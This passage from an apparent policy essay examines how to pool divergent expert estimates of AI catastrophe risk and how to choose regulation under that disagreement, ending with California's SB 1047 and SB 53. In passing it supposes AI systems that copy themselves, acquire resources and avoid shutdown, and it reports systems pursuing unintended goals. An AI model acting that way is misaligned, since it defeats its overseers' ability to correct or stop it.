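With equal weights, the example gives 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.06%. The linear pool is simple and often beats more complex methods that fit past data too closely. But differences between small probabilities barely affect it. If the sceptic switched from 0.12% to one in a billion, the pool would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%.

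The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)).

With equal weights, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptic's odds are about 0.0012 and the worried participant's are 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates the appeal of logarithmic pooling with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all their probability between the other two. A second expert does the same after checking the second bed. Together they have almost ruled out two beds, yet the linear pool gives the third bed slightly less than 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%.

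But a logarithmic pool can let one very confident sceptic overwhelm everybody else. If the sceptic in the example said one in a billion, the pooled probability would fall from 1.7% to 0.0016%, even though the other expert still said 20%. If Huang meant his 0% literally, the pooled odds would be zero however many experts disagreed with him.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each pool also has an inconsistency that the other avoids. The linear pool's result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose both experts learn of an incident that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they update first, their probabilities become 0.48% and 50%, which average 25.2%. If an official pools their original probabilities and then updates the average, the result is 30.9%. The logarithmic pool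 gives 6.5% in either order.

The logarithmic pool can give inconsistent answers when a question is split into parts. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and 9% from misuse, and another gives the same figures the other way round. Both put the total at 10%, assuming that only one of the two can happen. But the logarithmic pool gives each cause about 3.1%, or 6.1% in total, while the linear pool gives each 5%, or 10% in total. No formula avoids both problems. The inconsistency matters to an official, even though some statisticians think it doesn't matter in general because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one. The official should ask the experts directly about the question the policy depends on instead of adding up pooled answers to its parts.

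### Why the choice of rule matters so much

Imagine a panel of four people, each of whom is either a sceptic who says 0.12% or a worried expert who says 20%.

| Panel | Median | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sceptics, one worried expert | 0.12% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| Two of each | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| One sceptic, three worried experts | 20% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The linear pool triples when the panel changes from mostly sceptical to mostly worried. It is almost six times the logarithmic pool on the evenly split panel, and eleven times on the sceptical one. A campaigner who wanted a high number would therefore gain more by switching from the logarithmic to the linear pool than by packing a panel that already used the linear pool. Membership matters more under the other rules. The same change of panel raises the median from 0.12% to 20%, which is a reason to distrust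 medians when opinion falls into two camps.

The rules suit different beliefs about why experts disagree. The linear pool suits someone who thinks one expert is right and the other wrong, with an even chance of each, because 10.06% is then the average over the two possibilities. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if both experts are interpreting similar evidence with different errors. Neyman shows that it gives the probability a hypothetical expert would reach if their evidence had the average strength of the actual experts' evidence.

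The AI dispute looks more like the first case. The 2023 participants seemed to differ in their worldviews, and the average of two worldviews isn't necessarily a sensible worldview. That favours the linear pool for estimating expected harm. The logarithmic pool has the better record on real forecasting questions, but that record comes mostly from events with checkable outcomes, such as elections and wars. For AI catastrophe, it would be sensible to calculate both and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

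### When to push a pooled figure towards 0 or 1

Sometimes experts all give the same probability, but the right combined probability is more extreme. Neyman uses the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Before seeing a flip, everyone should give heads a 50% chance. An expert who sees one flip land heads should raise the probability of heads on the next flip to two thirds. If two experts saw the same flip, the right combined probability is also two thirds. If they saw different flips and both landed heads, it is three quarters, because the second flip is new evidence.

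Forecasters call this adjustment *extremizing*, and it has worked well in practice. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested their formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it outperformed several common ways of combining them. According to Neyman, they got good results by doubling the average shift in log odds. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds mathematically that a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to worsen it.

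Extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%, because it is further from the base rate.

There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe, and the choice greatly affects an extremized forecast. Doubling the 1.7% pool's distance from the base rate, measured in log-odds, gives 0.03% if the base rate is 50% and 0.6% if it is 5%. If the base rate is 1%, the result is 2.9%, which is higher than the pool itself. An official who extremized the pool would mostly be reporting their own choice of base rate.

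Shared evidence also weakens the case for extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts rely on information they all have, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average. Christiano, LeCun and most of the people who answer surveys have read about the same break-ins and benchmark results. Extremizing would be easier to justify if the experts had seen different evidence and past cases supplied a base rate, for example, if a security specialist, a grid engineer and a company insider had each studied different records before forecasting whether an AI agent will cause a large power cut next year.

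### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Experts who make the same mistakes add little to one another. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

A panel of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

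*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 1.98. It can never exceed 1/*r*, so a thousand more experts would not raise it above 2. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 100 experts are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) also concluded in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the loss of precision can be "remarkably large" and that the value of each further source may fall very quickly.

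When experts' errors are correlated, a longer list of signatories may give officials little extra evidence. More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If each signature stood for an estimate of the risk, and the errors in these estimates had a correlation of 0.1, the shorter list would be equivalent to 9.7 independent experts and the longer one to 9.9. The roughly 820 extra names would add less than a fifth of one independent expert. The real correlation may be higher than 0.1, because many signatories trained in the same few laboratories, work for the same handful of companies and learned the case for AI risk from the same books and essays.

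Sceptics share sources of error too. Researchers who lived through earlier waves of AI hype may all have learned to discount predictions of rapid progress, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. A hundred people may agree because they are all right. A shared background doesn't guarantee agreement either, since LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. Nobody can calculate *r* for predictions of extinction, because that would require knowing the errors. The formula still shows why it helps to add people from a different school of thought to a panel. Ten experts from one school, with a correlation of 0.5, provide as much information as 1.8 independent experts. Five from that school and five from another, with the same correlation within each school and none between them, provide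 as much as 3.3.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they understand the limits of their own knowledge. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the method in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. The organisers mix the questions they care about with *seed questions*, whose answers they know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

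If an expert's ranges are well judged, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest value, and 5% above that. The *calibration score* is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the stated ranges were correct. With ten seed questions, an expert whose four counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores 0.83, the highest possible. An expert whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002. This expert was badly overconfident, because six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine.

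An expert could get a good calibration score just by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also includes an *information score*, which is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but it is often set to zero if their calibration falls below a minimum level.

Of 322 experts who answered questions about their own subjects in studies before 2006, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, a common threshold for acceptable performance. Combining their judgements produced much better calibration than most of them achieved individually. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often work as well as performance weights for a best estimate, but performance weights better capture the uncertainty around it.

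A government could use this method for AI questions with checkable answers, such as how long the tasks that AI agents can complete will be next year, or how many serious incidents companies will report. The method would be much harder to use for extinction, because seed questions should match the real ones in subject and form, and no seed question resembles extinction by AI. There is little reason to think that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another. Extinction is also a yes-or-no question, and the version of the method for such questions needs many more seed questions and has rarely been used.

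Policymakers can still use one part of the method by having everyone involved commit to a rule for combining the experts' answers before seeing them. The rule can change the result sixfold, so a government that chose it afterwards would struggle to show that it hadn't picked the number it wanted.

### Discussing before pooling

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts estimate alone, discuss the results together, and then revise their estimates privately. The organisers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the extremes, a format that reduces overconfidence.

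Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI used the protocol in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to estimate how much AI helps cyber attackers. They broke each type of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at every step, and the damage. They then asked experts how AI of a given ability would change these. Typically, they described the hardest coding task an AI system could complete and asked how likely a criminal group with access to that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning during the discussion. To check whether a cybersecurity reviewer was paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of twelve estimates and their justifications. The reviewer objected to all three.

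A common mistake is to average each of the experts' inputs separately, which can produce a forecast far from what any of them expects. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attacks a year with a 0.1% success rate, and another expects ten attacks with a 10% success rate. Both expect one successful attack a year, but averaging their inputs gives 505 attacks with a 5.05% success rate, or more than 25 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues avoided this by running many computer simulations and, in each one, taking every input from a single expert chosen at random. This keeps each expert's assumptions together, and the resulting linear pool of whole forecasts shows how much the experts disagree.

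Completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. The team says its method probably underestimates rare extreme losses and would model those separately. It believes the approach could also work for loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyber attacks, for which there are past incidents to compare with.

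AI models could reduce the cost. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave language models different expert personas and had them exchange anonymous estimates and revise them. These panels were good at predicting how AI agents would score on security tests, and agreed with human panels about most quantities. They differed most from them where every panel was least certain, including on long-range projections. Five personas running on one model are also not independent. They have the same training and probably many of the same errors, so together they may be worth little more than one adviser.

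### What a forecasting tournament found

The best evidence on whether good forecasters take AI risk more or less seriously comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts). Between June and October 2022, they made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in four stages. The tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

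The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

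Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
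| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence. The experts may also just have expected more technological change of every kind. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was disappointing. The median expert forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

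Accuracy on the 38 questions did not predict participants' views about long-term risk; the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Following the best forecasters therefore does not settle the dispute. The results also remove a popular reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, since the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI and about as accurate overall. However, underestimating AI progress does not necessarily mean they underestimated its danger, and 38 questions, most of them about other subjects, are too few to rule out a modest link between accuracy and views on risk. The next large set of answers will come in 2030.

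Prominent individuals have also overestimated or underestimated AI progress. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations.

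These mistakes show that neither side has always been right, but they don't measure either man's forecasting skill. Opponents remember the most embarrassing remarks and forget the accurate ones, and neither man attached a probability to his forecast. Supporting Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong would require a complete list of them. A parliament could start compiling such a record for its own witnesses now by asking each of them for dated probabilities on a few dozen questions that will have answers within two years.

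### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should stop using these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

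Estimates of the probability of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones, but no such theory covers AI. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation.

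Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't make up for lacking a method, because ordinary scoring can't detect whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, it would take around a hundred million questions to tell them apart confidently. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and then spend their time with others who believe the same. Combining the experts' estimates would not remove this bias if they all share it.

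Their deepest objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "experts guessed 10%" does not explain the restriction. They find it telling that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist while putting the risk at 15%.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies to them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024). He argues that governments have always had to act on risks they could not calculate precisely, including climate change and pandemics. He adds that if the state could never restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject, much existing law would be illegitimate. He favours precaution where a new technology poses a real risk of catastrophe. He also argues that the estimates have a basis in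 precedent. AI already outperforms humans in some areas, existing systems have pursued goals that their makers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. An expert can use such precedents to estimate the probability of each step in a catastrophe scenario, then multiply the results.

Tokson is right that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, but his defence of the probability estimates is weaker. He says that a majority of AI experts give extinction or its equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the wording, so "a majority" is correct for at most one wording. Multiplying the probabilities of each step doesn't give a very precise estimate either, because disagreements about the steps compound. The extinction of other species is also weak evidence about whether anyone will build an AI system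 with the goal of displacing us.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case as well. They get their figure of a hundred million questions by comparing overall scores, which rare events barely affect. Checking the probabilities directly would take far fewer questions. Suppose someone assigns a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million. If none of about 300 such independent events occurred, that would be enough to reject the 1% figure at the usual 5% level. This check would catch a general habit of exaggerating rare risks, though it would not show whether a particular estimate of extinction was right. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that officials should prefer the estimates of trained forecasters to those of AI experts, if they used any at all. The tournament's later results do not support that preference.

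They are less cautious about their own predictions, saying that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. As one reader commented beneath the essay, it is hard to be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. But their main point is persuasive. No government should present 3%, 10% or any other pooled figure to the public as a measured probability of extinction, and a law that depends on the exact figure is poorly founded.

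### What a pooled number is still good for

Pooled probabilities are more useful for comparisons than as estimates of the risk itself. If the same panel's median rises from 2% to 4% between two surveys that use the same wording, its members have become more worried, even if both figures are far from the truth. Similarly, the difference between a panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress shows how much its members think the pace affects the risk.

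Pooling can also show when officials don't need to settle an argument over numbers. They can assess a policy at both 1.7% and 10.1%. If it is worth doing at both probabilities, they can stop arguing about which pooling formula to use. If it is worth doing only at the higher one, their decision depends on the choice of formula, and they should disclose that rather than report only an average. Under a rule requiring action above 5%, for example, whoever picked the formula would determine whether officials had to act.

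Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, whose accuracy people can later check. Pooling can help most with these forecasts, though the tournament suggests that officials should always put a simple trend line next to the experts' median.

Policymakers should keep the full set of estimates when experts fall into separate camps or when someone will use the number in a further calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is either 0.12% per decade or 20% per decade, with an even chance of each. The average for the first decade is 10.06%. An analyst who assumed that rate for five decades would calculate a total risk of 41%. But the five-decade risk is 0.6% if the low figure is right and 67% if the high one is, so the correct average is 34%. The analyst can avoid the error by running the calculation separately for each expert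 and then averaging the results.

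## How to choose policy while experts still disagree

Two experts whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred can still want the same law, because a precaution that costs little enough is worth taking at either estimate. An official can identify such precautions with one line of arithmetic.

### When the split matters

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *e* of the risk. The expected loss it prevents is *e* × *p* × *L*, so it pays for itself if

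*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the measure's threshold. The table applies it to the two camps from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for three measures that would each remove a fifth of the risk (*e* = 0.2).

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Sceptic at 0.12% | Worried expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of *L* | 0.05% | Accept | Accept |
| 1% of *L* | 5% | Refuse | Accept |
| 6% of *L* | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |

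By the sceptic's estimate, each measure prevents an expected loss of 0.024% of *L*, which is more than twice the cost of the first measure but a fortieth of the cost of the second. By the worried expert's estimate, each prevents an expected loss of 4% of *L*, which exceeds the cost of the second measure but not the third. The experts' dispute and the choice of pooling formula therefore affect only the decision about the second measure.

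The size of *L* determines which row a real proposal belongs in. If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each, less than a tenth of the figure US regulators commonly use, *L* is $8,000 trillion. The first measure then costs $800 billion and the second $80 trillion, most of a year's world output. Few proposed AI laws would cost even $800 billion, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should favour most of them if they would cut that risk by a fifth.

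That condition is hard to meet. Nobody can measure *e* for a law that doesn't exist yet, and for many proposals it is probably tiny. A law that removed a ten-thousandth of the risk would be worth less than $1 billion to the sceptic. Very alarmed people can also refuse a measure because *e* is too small. If an expert who puts the risk at 20% thinks a superintelligence would easily get round the second measure, making *e* only 0.002, the threshold rises to 500%, which no probability can reach. It is also suspicious that the decision rule justifies greater expense as *L* grows. Someone who adds all future generations to the loss can justify almost any expense at almost any probability, even an invented one.

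Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would emphasize *e*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the systems, so AI development is not a roll of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the right choices could make the risk very small. Officials who spend a whole hearing on *p* may never ask the witnesses how much a given law would change it.

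### What precaution costs

*C* includes much more than the cost of compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts for three infectious diseases imply that slow AI progress would mean over a million more deaths in 2050 alone. A sceptic who thinks the danger is negligible believes a slowdown would cause those deaths for no benefit.

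Rules also outlast the conditions that made them sensible. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A training run that costs $100 million when the law passes will cost about $3 million ten years later, so a law written for the largest companies will also cover small ones unless someone amends it.

An agency that can stop a company from training a model could use that power to reward allies or protect incumbents. That danger exists even when there is no agreed rule. LawAI, a legal research organisation, criticised the federal government's abrupt restriction of a model in June 2026 for relying on powers never designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process.

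### Alternatives to averaging

An average of 10% describes neither camp's view. Some decision theorists prefer rules that use the whole range of credible probabilities instead of an average.

The most cautious rule judges each option by the worst credible estimate. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it in 1989. The official works out each option's expected result under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose worst result is least bad. If the range is 0.12% to 20%, the worst expected loss from doing nothing is 20% of *L*. With the 1% measure, it is 17% of *L* (16% plus the 1% cost), so the official adopts the measure.

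This rule treats the worried camp as if they were right, and its result depends on who counts as credible. The gloomiest respondent at February's summit on existential risk put the risk at 95%, though from any cause and not just AI. Counting that answer as credible would justify spending up to 19% of *L* on the same reduction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long raised another objection to precaution, that regulation has worst cases too. An official who assumes the worst about AI but only average competence from its regulator is applying the rule to AI and not to regulation.

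In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of the worst and best results. With a weight of *α* on the worst, the official acts as though the risk were *α* × 20% + (1 − *α*) × 0.12%. The 1% measure then passes if *α* is above about 0.25. But no evidence can show what *α* should be, so an official who wants the measure can choose 0.3 and one who doesn't can choose 0.2. The average also ignores everyone between the extremes, and it gives the same answer whether one expert in a hundred says 20% or ninety-nine do.

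Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, which treats rival views as separate models of the world and looks for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. One common test uses regret, the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. If the government adopts the 1% measure and the sceptics are right, its regret is just under 1% of *L*. If it refuses and the worried camp is right, its regret is 3%. Adopting the measure therefore has the smaller maximum regret. Refusing the 6% measure causes no regret under either model. But the models may have no acceptable policy in common. Someone who believes that only an international pause can prevent extinction will think every measure LeCun could tolerate is inadequate, and the policies that do tolerably well under both models may do so because they change very little.

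Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, argues that the confidence a decision requires should rise with the stakes. On his account, an official holds several ranges for the risk, one inside another, and is more confident in the wider ones. Suppose the official's best guess is that the risk is between 6% and 12%, but they are confident only that it is between 0.12% and 20%. A pilot scheme with a hundredth of the cost and a hundredth of the effect of the 1% measure has the same threshold, 5%. The narrow range is enough for such a small decision, and all of it is above 5%, so the official should run the pilot. The full measure calls for the wide range, which includes values both below and above 5%, so the probabilities alone no longer determine whether to adopt it.

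Hill's rule matches how careful people behave, and it explains why someone might back a trial but hesitate over a national law with the same ratio of benefit to cost. It doesn't help much with the hardest choices, because doing nothing about a possible extinction is also a high-stakes decision, and the rule gives no reason to put the burden of proof on one side rather than the other. The sceptics win by default if governments must be highly confident before they restrict companies, while the worried side wins by default if companies must show that a system is safe before they train it, as Bengio wants.

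Officials can still test a proposal against all four rules. The 0.01% measure passes all of them, but the 1% measure passes only some, so a minister who adopts the 1% measure should say which attitude to risk led to the decision.

### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem of when to act an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they act.

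An official can put a rough value on waiting. If they think each camp is equally likely to be right, adopting the 1% measure now brings an expected net gain of about 1% of *L*. If they could first learn which camp was right, they would adopt the measure only if it was the worried one, and gain 3% half the time, or 1.5% on average. Knowing which camp is right is therefore worth about 0.5% of *L*, half the cost of the measure.

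But the measure does nothing while the official waits. Once the delay forfeits more than about 24% of the risk reduction, the loss outweighs the value of the knowledge gained. By Christiano's September figures, 27% of the three-year risk falls in the first year. On that timetable, waiting twelve months for a study would lose slightly more than it gained even if the study settled the whole dispute, which no study is likely to do.

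The calculation changes if the government can repeal the measure after a year, with nine tenths of the cost still unspent. Acting now, and repealing if the sceptics turn out to be right, then gains about 1.45% on average, nearly as much as knowing from the start who was right. Waiting does better only if a year's delay loses less than about 2.5% of the benefit. The calculation assumes that the government would repeal the measure, but agencies acquire staff and allies, and legislatures seldom abolish them.

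Companies make irreversible choices too. Officials can lift a ban on publishing a model's weights, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because if a cure arrives two years late, some people will have died waiting for it.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) sort responses along these lines in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Their report came from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and several European institutes. They recommend quick containment for harms that happen often and spread fast, and steady monitoring for slow effects such as those on jobs and schools. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to undo, they want tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down.

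In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued for waiting. It said policymakers should spend most of their limited time on more urgent harms, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. This position was defensible on the evidence of 2025, but the reason for it soon stopped holding. By June 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The commentary's weakness was that it named no specific observation that should end the wait, so a government that followed it would not have known when to stop waiting.

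### Agreeing on a trigger

A *triggered commitment* fills that gap by setting out in advance which observation would bring a rule into force and what companies must then do. AI companies already make such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Their common components include thresholds at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Nvidia is one of the twelve, although its chief executive puts the chance of AI doomsday at 0%. However, the companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them.

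Opponents can support the same law if it takes effect only when a specified finding is made, even if they disagree about how likely that finding is. Consider a measure that costs 0.1% of *L* and removes a fifth of the risk, so it is worth having only if the risk is above 0.5%. The median sceptic in the 2023 study put the risk near 0.1% and should refuse it. But that sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%, which would justify the measure, if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The same sceptic gave this finding only a 1% chance, so a law triggered by it would have an expected cost of 0.001% of *L*. The median worried participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and would think the law well worth its cost if it took effect.

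The worried side gives up more in this bargain. If the finding raised its estimate to about 30%, as it did for one participant, the triggered law would be worth about 1.5% of *L* to that side, compared with 3.9% for adopting the measure at once. In the other three cases out of four, evaluators find nothing and the law never applies, but the worried participants still think most of the danger lies in those cases.

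Triggers also need something to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) objected that the requirements in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules form "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Tests for severe risks come first in that sequence, but there is no agreed way to run them. Qiao and colleagues want thresholds for catastrophic risks set in advance, but they also write that the conditions that could set off such risks remain insufficiently understood. A trigger also cannot respond to incidents that nobody reports, and fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

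These are good reasons to build evaluation and reporting systems first, but weaker reasons to leave the response undecided until the evidence arrives. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient, slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A legislature that slow does better to debate its response before it needs one.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. It divided some of the field's most eminent people. Hinton and Bengio supported it and signed a letter that called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom. Li argued that the bill would punish developers for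 what other people did with their models and damage open-source software and university research.

Li's objections concern *C*, the cost of the bill, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% could share them. Officials would have missed this if they had seen the dispute only as one between people who believe in the risk and people who doubt it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill had attracted intense lobbying because it would have set a de facto national standard. The law firm Linklaters notes that some senior figures in Newsom's party opposed it.

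In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with sceptics who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if the model was not used in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not mention the disagreement among scientists in the message.

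Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the missing analysis. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) lists its leaders as Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li had campaigned against the bill, and none of the three was known for warning of extinction. A panel meant to represent the experts' disagreement would have included Bengio or someone who shared his view.

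The group's report, which the California Governor's Office (2025) released on 17 June 2025, was more receptive to the worried side than the group's leadership might suggest. The group said it was uncertain about extreme risks and did not try to decide who was right, but it added that if the most worried analysts were correct, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious. It recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that outsiders verify those disclosures, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

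Wiener then wrote a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
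| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | None required |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Revision | A new state board updates the rules | A state department recommends updates each year |

The opponents of SB 1047 got most of what they asked for. SB 53 imposes no shutdown duty, grants no power to block a dangerous release, and exempts small companies from its heaviest requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

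Supporters got a law that gives legal force to promises companies had made voluntarily and creates a channel for reporting problems. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) welcomed the law and reported that it had support from both parties. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's leaders said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. This careful wording fits the law, which leaves out the independent verification they had recommended.

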